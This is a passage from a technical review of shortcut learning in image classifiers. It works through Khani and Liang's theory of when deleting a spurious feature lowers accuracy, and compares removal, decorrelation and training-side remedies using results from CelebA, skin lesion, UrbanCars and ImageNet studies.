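where θ and β are lists of true weights. The shortcut therefore adds no information about the target once z is known.

The model has fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Research on gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, motivates this assumption.

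Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and one training example. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + a·z₂, where a is a fixed number. In the training example, z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

Without the shortcut, the model learns the weights (2, 0). It gives z₂ no weight because z₂ was zero in training. With the shortcut, it can fit the example more cheaply by giving a weight of 1 to z₁ and 1 to s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

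z₁ + s = z₁ + z₁ + a·z₂ = 2z₁ + a·z₂,

so it acts as if its weights were (2, a). The true weight of z₂ is 2. The model with the shortcut is wrong by |a − 2| for each unit of z₂, and the model without it is wrong by 2:

| a | Error with the shortcut | Error without it | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | Helps |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Hurts |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Hurts |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Hurts |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Helps |

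Deletion lowers accuracy whenever a lies between 0 and 4. For example, suppose a model estimates how much time a bird spends on water, where z₁ describes the bird's bill and z₂ its feet. The training picture hides the feet, but a lake in the background often goes with webbed feet, so the model can use the lake to guess what the feet are like. Without the lake, the model treats the feet as irrelevant.

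A third feature shows how deletion can help one group and hurt another. Let the true weights be (2, 2, 2), let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and let the training example be (1, 0, 0). With the shortcut, the model acts as if its weights were (2, 2, −2), and without it they are (2, 0, 0). In a group whose members differ only in z₂, deletion raises the error from 0 to 2 per unit. In a group whose members differ only in z₃, it lowers the error from 4 to 2. (Khani and Liang accidentally swap these two features when they discuss the example.)

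### The exact condition

The general result separates directions in which the training examples vary from directions they never show. Let Π be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in the directions seen in training, so that I − Π keeps the unseen part. The model gives the shortcut the weight

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

For a test image, let t = θᵀ(I − Π)z be the part of the target that comes from unseen directions, and q = βᵀ(I − Π)z the same part of the shortcut. The model without the shortcut misses t entirely, so its mean squared error is E[t²]. The model with the shortcut has an error of E[(t − wq)²]. Deletion therefore hurts exactly when

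w and E[tq] have the same sign, and |w| < 2·|E[tq]| / E[q²].

The condition holds when the shortcut and the target are related in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the training data, and the weight on the shortcut is not too large for the strength of that relation. In the two-feature example, w = 1, t = 2z₂ and q = a·z₂, so the condition becomes a > 0 and 1 < 4/a, which again means a is between 0 and 4. Each group has its own averages E[tq] and E[q²], so the condition can hold for one group and fail for another.

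One might expect deletion to be safe if the target and the shortcut depend on different core features. A small example shows why it isn't. Let y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₂ + z₄, and let the only training example be (1, 1, 0, 0). Without the shortcut, the model learns the weights (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). With it, the model acts as if its weights were (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3), because z₁ and z₂ happened to occur together in training. The true answer is 1 for both of these test images:

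| Test image | With the shortcut | Without it | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | Hurts |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | −1/3 | 0 | Helps |

Khani and Liang prove that such pairs of test sets exist for any true weights, provided there are at least four features and θ and β are not proportional. However, deletion cannot increase the error if the target and the shortcut depend on different features and the test features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

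A balanced dataset offers no guarantee either. Take four training examples, one for each combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1, so that the shortcut says nothing about the target. Suppose that their core features do not overlap, which reduces the shortcut's weight to

w = Σ(s·y/‖z‖²) / (1 + Σ(s²/‖z‖²)),

where ‖z‖² measures how strong an example's core features are. If all four are equally strong, w is zero. But if ‖z‖² is 1 in the two examples where s and y agree and 4 in the other two, w is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Strong core features can fit a label with small weights, so a shortcut saves most on examples whose core features are faint. Balancing the counts does not balance this saving. Whether deletion then helps depends, as before, on the unseen directions.

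A developer cannot observe those directions in the training data, so the condition is more useful for explaining a drop in accuracy than for predicting one. Khani and Liang do prove that removing the shortcut never increases the model's worst-case error if the shortcut can take any value within a suitable range, whatever the core features are.

### Portraits, digits and comments

Khani and Liang then tested small neural networks, to which the proofs do not apply. The main test used CelebA portraits. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the shortcut was whether they were wearing earrings. The network trained on only 1,000 labelled portraits, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The last column gives the accuracy of the network that uses the shortcut when each person's earrings value is set to whichever is worse for the network:

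| Group | Share of portraits | With the shortcut | Without it | With the shortcut at its worse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but the changes for some groups were much larger. Accuracy rose 25.8 points for people with only earrings and fell 10.9 points for people with both lipstick and earrings. The average fell even though the worst group improved greatly, because the groups that lost accuracy make up about two thirds of the portraits.

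Stanford AI Lab explains that the researchers turned each portrait into a list of numbers and added one more number for whether the person was wearing earrings. They removed the shortcut by leaving out that number, so the earrings stayed in the picture. The test therefore separates the effect on learning from any damage done by editing, but it does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by painting the earrings out. The earrings in the picture may also still affect the predictions of a network without the extra number.

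A second test, Double-MNIST, placed pairs of handwritten digits side by side. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit belonged to the same class in 90% of pairs. The shortcut was again a separate input, the label of the right digit. Without it, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1% overall and from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs, but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on pairs that did not match.

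Only the third test deleted something from the content itself. It replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder in a task to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for non-toxic ones. But the deletion also made the model miss more abuse. On comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points for toxic comments and rose by 19 points for harmless ones.

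### More data and larger networks

If accuracy falls because the training data leave some directions unseen, it should fall less with more data. In Double-MNIST, the accuracy gap between models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew. The large losses in some groups may therefore be partly due to training sets of only 1,000 images.

Later theory gives a reason why some loss may remain. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure a model's reliance on a background by swapping the object in front of it. If a truck replaces a boat on a blue background, a model that ignores the background should no longer lean towards "boat". Their measure is

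C = Cov(output for the new object on the old background, original label),

which is zero if the model ignores the background.

In linear regression with more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, C is zero on average. A moderate penalty often improves accuracy on ordinary test data, but it also increases C. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where C is positive and still rises with the penalty. A developer who tunes a model on ordinary images will therefore tend to select one that relies somewhat on the background.

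The problem remains in very large models even without the penalty. The researchers prove that one simple type of model, with many more parameters than training examples, behaves like a linear model with a penalty even when trained without one. In their experiments, a two-layer neural network also kept relying on the spurious feature when trained with almost no penalty.

### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled images

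Khani and Liang propose to recover the lost accuracy with robust self-training, a method that Liang and other researchers had developed earlier to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs. It has three steps:

1. Train a model that uses the shortcut on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a second model, without the shortcut, on both sets.

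In the two-feature example, an unlabelled image with z = (0, 1) has s = a, so the first model labels it a. The second model isn't given s, but it learns from this label that z₂ should have the weight a. In the linear case, with enough unlabelled images, the two models make identical predictions, but the second model's predictions no longer change when the shortcut is altered. The second model also copies the first model's mistakes, so if a is 5, self-training brings back an error that deletion would have reduced.

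With 50,000 unlabelled images, the method recovered most of the loss on CelebA and all of it on Double-MNIST:

| Test | With the shortcut | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| CelebA, lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Double-MNIST, all pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
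| Double-MNIST, different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |

On CelebA, people with only earrings kept nearly all of their accuracy gain, although the theory predicts that their accuracy would return to 33.3%. On Double-MNIST, pairs with different digits lost more than two thirds of their gain. A developer who uses the method therefore needs to check the accuracy of each group as well as the average.

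Self-training helped less with the toxic comments, raising accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic only when they refer to particular groups, so deleting the identity term removes part of the evidence. Some labels were also biased, and unlabelled data cannot fix either problem.

### Deleting one of two shortcuts

Images often contain several shortcuts, and deleting one can make a model rely more on the others. Khani and Liang show this with true weights of (2, 2, 2), a training example of (1, 0, 0), and two shortcuts, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃:

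| Shortcuts available | Weight on s₁ | Weight on s₂ | The model acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 2/3 | (2, −2, −2) |
| Only s₁ | 1 | – | (2, −3, 0) |
| Neither | – | – | (2, 0, 0) |

With both shortcuts, the model fits the example using a combination of three weights. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ from 2/3 to 1, because s₁ replaces part of s₂'s contribution to the fit. The error per unit of z₃ falls from 4 to 2, but the error per unit of z₂ rises from 4 to 5. With both shortcuts removed, each error is 2.

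A test on CelebA supports the same conclusion, but the paper is inconsistent about which two shortcuts it used. One was hair colour, and the other is given as a necklace in the table, lipstick in the caption and earrings in the main text. The main text is probably right, because the figures for the model with one shortcut are identical to those for earrings in the main experiment. If so, removing hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with only earrings and from 81.8% to 79.6% for people with only lipstick. Overall accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%.

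Alavi derives a rule for which groups lose in classification. It assumes that the cues are independent within each class, that training data are plentiful and that the editor neutralises the shortcut in every training image. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p then has a strength of ln(p/(1 − p)). That gives 2.44 for a bird whose appearance is 92% reliable, 2.94 for a background that is 95% reliable and 2.20 for a watermark that is 90% reliable. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right class and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is positive. For pictures in which the bird's own appearance points to the right class, the totals are:

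| Misleading cues | Nothing neutralised | Watermark neutralised | Background neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 5.39 | 4.64 | 2.44 |
| Background | 1.70 | −0.50 | 4.64 | 2.44 |
| Watermark | 3.19 | 5.39 | 0.25 | 2.44 |
| Both | −2.70 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 2.44 |

Neutralising only the watermark makes the classifier misclassify birds on a misleading background, because the watermark had helped outweigh the background. Neutralising only the background is enough for the classifier to get every group right, since the bird then outweighs the watermark. Under Alavi's assumptions, neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for a particular group.

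The watermarked bird photographs followed this pattern. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% in the group where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Neutralising the background as well raised it to 98.2%.

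## How the remedies compare when tested side by side

Comparing remedies is harder than testing one of them against ordinary training. An ordinary test set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, so using the shortcut raises a model's score. A lower score can therefore result from a remedy that works or from one that damages the model.

Researchers have two ways around this. One is a *reversed test set*, in which the correlation runs in the opposite direction from training. The other is to use images from a different source. In the earlier example, where 95% of the training birds are on their usual background, three simple rules would score as follows:

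| Rule | Ordinary test set | Balanced test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Bird | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reversed set shows whether a model relies on the background, but a remedy can raise the score on it by 45 points just by erasing everything the model has learned. A model that overcorrected and used water to predict a landbird would score 95%. Test images from another source avoid this problem, but they differ in other ways, such as the camera and the difficulty of the cases, and they may contain the same shortcut.

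### Diagnosing skin lesions without seeing them

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) used both kinds of test to compare a form of removal with a remedy applied during training. It started from a 2019 finding that networks could distinguish malignant from benign lesions fairly well even when the lesion was covered.

They repeated that experiment with the background removed. In 2,594 photographs from the ISIC archive, they replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the same pixel of the average training image. They did this in both the training and the test images. The table gives the AUC:

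| Lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Blacked out along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Under a black rectangle | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Under a rectangle covering at least 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With the original background, the networks reached 71–77% without seeing the lesion. Some of this may be legitimate, because the surrounding skin can help with the diagnosis. But with a rectangle over the lesion and an average background, the images differed almost only in the rectangle's size and position, and the AUC was still 67%. Dermatologists consider a lesion's size, but the photographs have no common scale, so its size in the picture is an unreliable guide to its actual size.

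To find the shortcuts, the researchers marked seven artefacts by hand in the ISIC images and in 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. The artefacts were dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The network may combine many weak cues, as in the earlier example of 25 cues, or it may rely on differences that people cannot see, such as small variations in equipment. The researchers think the second is more likely. The networks could detect the artefacts that the researchers had marked, since classifiers trained to find them had AUCs of 85–98% on whole images and 71–98% with 90% of the pixels covered.

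### Two remedies on a reversed test set

The researchers then divided the images so that the artefacts were strongly linked to the diagnosis in training and linked the opposite way in the test set. They compared ordinary training, the average background and gradient reversal, which trains the network to hide the artefacts. The gradient-reversal network had a separate output for each of the seven artefacts. They also tested the networks on the Atlas, both on its dermoscopic images, taken through a skin microscope, and on its ordinary clinical photographs. The table gives the AUCs:

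| Network | Training | Reversed test set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| ResNet18 | Average background | 62.4% | 70.5% | – |
| ResNet18 | Gradient reversal | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |
| Inception-v4 | Ordinary | 52.6% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| Inception-v4 | Average background | 55.8% | 72.4% | – |
| ResNet152 | Gradient reversal | 54.5% | 78.4% | 70.1% |

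With ResNet18, background removal worked much better than gradient reversal on the reversed test set, but gradient reversal worked better on the outside images. On the reversed test set, gradient reversal raised the AUC only from 44.7%, which is worse than chance, to 51.4%, which is about chance. Background removal raised it well above 50%, but slightly lowered the AUC on the dermoscopic Atlas images.

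The remedies are harder to compare in the larger networks, because the researchers tested gradient reversal in ResNet152 and the other two methods in Inception-v4. The largest gain they report on clinical photographs, from 63.4% to 70.1%, therefore combines a change of remedy with a change of network. Within ResNet18, the gain was 2.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On the reversed test set, removing the background improved performance by 17.7 points in ResNet18 but only 3.2 in Inception-v4.

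These results for removal assume that the developer also cleans new images. Otherwise, accuracy can fall. In *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery*, Ford, Hutchison and colleagues (2023) trained one network on aerial pictures of objects such as ships and vehicles, and another on the same objects cut out and placed on a blank background. On ordinary test pictures, the first network was right 88.2% of the time and the second 81.2%. The second seemed to treat the background as part of the object. When the test objects were also cut out, its accuracy rose to 88.8%.

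### Whether bias must be handled inside the model

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that bias "needs to be dealt with in the feature space", meaning inside the model rather than in the pixels, because hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion. Replacing the background does not remove the parts of these objects that fall inside the lesion's outline.

This is a good objection to background removal, but it does not rule out more precise editing, such as painting out the hair or the bubbles, which the researchers did not try. Removing the background left some artefacts in place and deleted the healthy skin, which held some useful evidence. Even so, background removal did better on the reversed test set than the method that works inside the model.

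Suppressing an artefact inside the model, instead of removing it from the image, may not separate it from the lesion either. The researchers checked which images their ordinary network treated as similar and found that it responded to oval shapes. Dark corners, gel bubbles, ink and the borders of large lesions can all produce such a shape, so suppressing that feature would also suppress information about the lesion. They tried to improve gradient reversal by using a larger training set, using stronger artefact detectors and applying it deeper in the network, but none of these helped. On this evidence, both approaches struggle when an artefact overlaps the lesion.

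### Cars with two shortcuts

Most of these tests measure reliance on one shortcut, or on several artefacts together. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested how a remedy for one shortcut affects reliance on a second. Its dataset, UrbanCars, consists of composite images, each with a car in the middle, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans.

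In the training images, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their class, such as an alley for a sedan. 95% also have a matching object, chosen independently of the background, such as a fire hydrant for a sedan or a cow for a truck. Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, one is misleading in 9.5%, and both are misleading in 0.25%.

The researchers report how many points of accuracy each model loses when the background, the object or both are misleading. The table converts these losses into accuracies. "Just Train Twice" trains a first model briefly, then gives extra weight to the images that model got wrong:

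| Method | Training mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| CutMix (pastes pieces of images into one another) | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Just Train Twice, after one pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
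| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, shows the pattern most clearly. When it was given only background labels, the model became much better at handling images with a misleading background but 17 points worse on images with a misleading object. Using only object labels had the opposite effect. In both cases, accuracy rose on images where both cues were misleading. This fits Alavi's rule that neutralising one shortcut can hurt particular groups without hurting the worst-performing one.

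When given both labels, group DRO lost fewer points of accuracy than ordinary training in all three tests, but a smaller loss did not always mean higher accuracy. With a misleading background, group DRO reached 80.7% and ordinary training 82.3%, because group DRO's accuracy on the training mix had fallen by 6 points.

Methods that guess the groups from a model's mistakes face a further problem, because the model learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary model's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The mistakes that Just Train Twice takes from its first model therefore reflect mainly the background after one pass, and reflect the object better after two. The method improves on a different shortcut in each case.

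Some reported increases in shortcut reliance are too small to be convincing. Li and colleagues count the decorrelation method of Chang and colleagues, which edits both the object and its surroundings, among those that strengthen the background shortcut, but its accuracy loss on the background test grew only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. The method also raised accuracy when both cues were misleading from 28.4% to 77.4%.

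### A watermark on cardboard boxes

The same researchers found a similar problem in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12–16 points, and they found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train it.

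They then tested remedies for three ImageNet shortcuts: watermarks, texture and backgrounds. Each of the first three remedies in the table varies one of these in the training pictures. In every case, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Smaller numbers are better throughout:

| Training pictures | Loss when a watermark appears | Gain on cartons | Loss when texture changes | Loss when background changes class |
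|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures changed | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each edit helped most with its own shortcut. Changing the textures seemed to increase reliance on the watermark, perhaps because restyling a picture can make a watermark stand out more. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three pictures, and several other increases are less than a point. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

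### One last layer for each kind of edit

The last-layer ensemble is the researchers' own remedy. It trains several last layers on the same features, one on unedited images and one on each kind of edit. A further layer estimates which kind of change a new image contains. If d stands for the kind of change, the final score is

score(x) = Σ P(d | x) · score_d(x), summed over every d.

For an image with an unusual texture, the layer trained on altered textures gets the most weight. This way, a single layer doesn't have to learn from conflicting edits. When the rest of the network is also trained, the method stops the layer that estimates d from changing the shared features, so that it doesn't make the shortcuts easier to read from them.

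On UrbanCars, where the edits swapped backgrounds and objects between classes, the ensemble kept its accuracy above 90% in every test. On ImageNet, a single last layer trained on all the edits did almost as well as the ensemble with watermarks, losing 6.7 points. When the texture changed, it lost 66.8 points, compared with about 61 for the ensemble. Averaging the layers equally, without estimating d, lost 17.8 points with watermarks.

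The method requires no shortcut labels for individual images, but the developer must know what kinds of shortcut to expect and be able to edit each one. The tests used the same kinds of change as the training edits, so they do not measure how well the ensemble performs when it meets a shortcut nobody anticipated.

### Six shortcuts in portraits

Pruning deletes connections inside a trained network and does not require anyone to name the shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists it among the remedies that change the model instead of the data. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) presents a version called PRUSC. It sorts the training images into clusters by the network's features, on the assumption that images with the same shortcut end up close together. It then deletes connections, usually about half of them,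 to bring images of the same class closer together across clusters and move images within a cluster apart. Finally, it trains the remaining network briefly on a small set drawn evenly from the clusters.

In recognising blond hair on CelebA, PRUSC reached 89.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.7% for group DRO and 88.3% for last-layer retraining, both of which used group labels. On Waterbirds, PRUSC reached 82.5%, below group DRO at 87.0% and last-layer retraining at 91.5%. On skin photographs with coloured patches, it reached 75.1%, close to the 77.7% for last-layer retraining, although its training images included no malignant lesions with patches, whereas the other two methods were trained on malignant images with patches pasted in.

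Le and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy for six possible shortcuts in CelebA. Group DRO had labels only for the person's sex:

| Possible shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 48.5% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| No beard | 42.3% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Heavy make-up | 79.0% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| Lipstick | 79.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Youth | 88.2% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
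| Pale skin | 87.1% | 87.4% | 89.0% |

PRUSC did well on five of the six attributes, but its worst-group accuracy for youth fell by 6.2 points. The paper describes an improvement for every attribute, although its own figures show this drop. Group DRO improved on attributes it had no labels for, probably because beards, make-up and lipstick are closely linked to sex in these portraits. CelebA is therefore an easier test than UrbanCars, where the two shortcuts are independent.

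### Recent comparisons that include edited images

Few papers have compared image editing with remedies that change how the model is trained. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, for example, compares its method with group DRO, Just Train Twice and several general ways of altering images, but not with deleting the artefact. *DDB* (2025) edits images with diffusion inpainting to balance the groups, and reports better results than existing methods on several benchmarks.

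In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five remedies using very little data. For every dataset except one that was already small, they used 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group. Their editing method, CFKD, uses a diffusion model to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A judge then decides whether the image's true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

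The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the groups for some of their tests. The two middle methods find the direction of the shortcut in the model's features, and then either delete it or penalise reliance on it:

| Task and shortcut | No remedy | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Direction deleted | Reliance penalised | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
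| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, colour cast in both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, colour cast in one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests and, unlike the other methods, needs no group labels. The researchers tried to obtain those labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, but could not get usable ones for four of the nine datasets. However, editing did not always work for the colour cast, a diffuse factor that comes from the hospital's equipment, and CFKD brought no improvement in one of the two tissue tests.

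The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its judge, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods never saw. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse images the network had already trained on, and only 32 of them in most tests. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. The methods that relied on group accuracy to choose their settings could not do so reliably, because a rare group usually had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

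Alavi compared edits of different quality. Waterbirds and UrbanCars consist of separate parts, so a program can replace a background or an object exactly. In other collections, a generative model has to make the edit. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious contains pictures of dog breeds in different landscapes, with either one or two training landscapes per breed:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one landscape | Spawrious, two landscapes |
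|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

Exact edits did better than every other method in the table, but generated edits usually did worse than the best training-side remedy. The main problem with generated edits was that they often failed to change the shortcut, though they seldom damaged the object. In the bird and car pictures, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type. None of the three editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. In CelebA, the editor had trouble changing a person's apparent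 sex without also changing the hair, and the method did no better than ordinary training.

Generated edits also took much more computing. Editing each dataset took 2 to 14 hours on a graphics processor, while training a classifier took at most about 20 minutes.

Alavi also tested a network trained to edit images in ways that fool the classifier, much like the "lens" of Müller and colleagues. This method barely improved on ordinary training. The network painted over the object itself, and the automatic CLIP-based check still accepted 79–92% of those edits.

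Exact editing had its largest advantage when very few images contradicted the shortcuts. In pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, each 95% reliable, an ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Last-layer retraining raised it to 43.6%, group DRO to 34.4%, and editing all four shortcuts to about 71%. That was close to the limit, since the animals alone supported an accuracy of only about 73%. But when Alavi added four more shortcuts and edited only the original four, accuracy fell by 42 points in the groups where only the new shortcuts were misleading.

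Results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. On UrbanCars, last-layer retraining with labels for both shortcuts reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy in Alavi's test, but only 44.5% accuracy in Li and colleagues' test on images where both shortcuts were misleading. Rankings that combine figures from separate papers are therefore unreliable.

### The three approaches compared

None of these comparisons includes removal in its most careful form, where an editor masks each artefact, fills the hole and makes matching edits in every class. The table therefore also draws on the separate tests of each approach:

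| | Removal | Decorrelation | Training-side remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | What the factor is and which images contain it | Usually what the factor is and which images contain it | From the group of every image to nothing beyond the class labels |
| Whether someone must locate the pixels | Yes, unless the edit changes the whole image | For swapping or repainting, but not for dropping or repeating images | No, except for explanation penalties |
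| Whether it covers diffuse factors | Partly, and often at the expense of core features | Yes, if enough exceptions exist or an editor can create them | Often, if labels or the model's features reveal the factor |
| What happens when the factor returns | The model may still react to it, so new images may need cleaning too | The model tends to ignore it if training showed it equally in every class | Reliance usually falls but may not disappear |
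| Main cost | Masks, residue and lost core features | Discarded images, or edits that fail or leave traces | Group labels, careful tuning and sometimes lower average accuracy |
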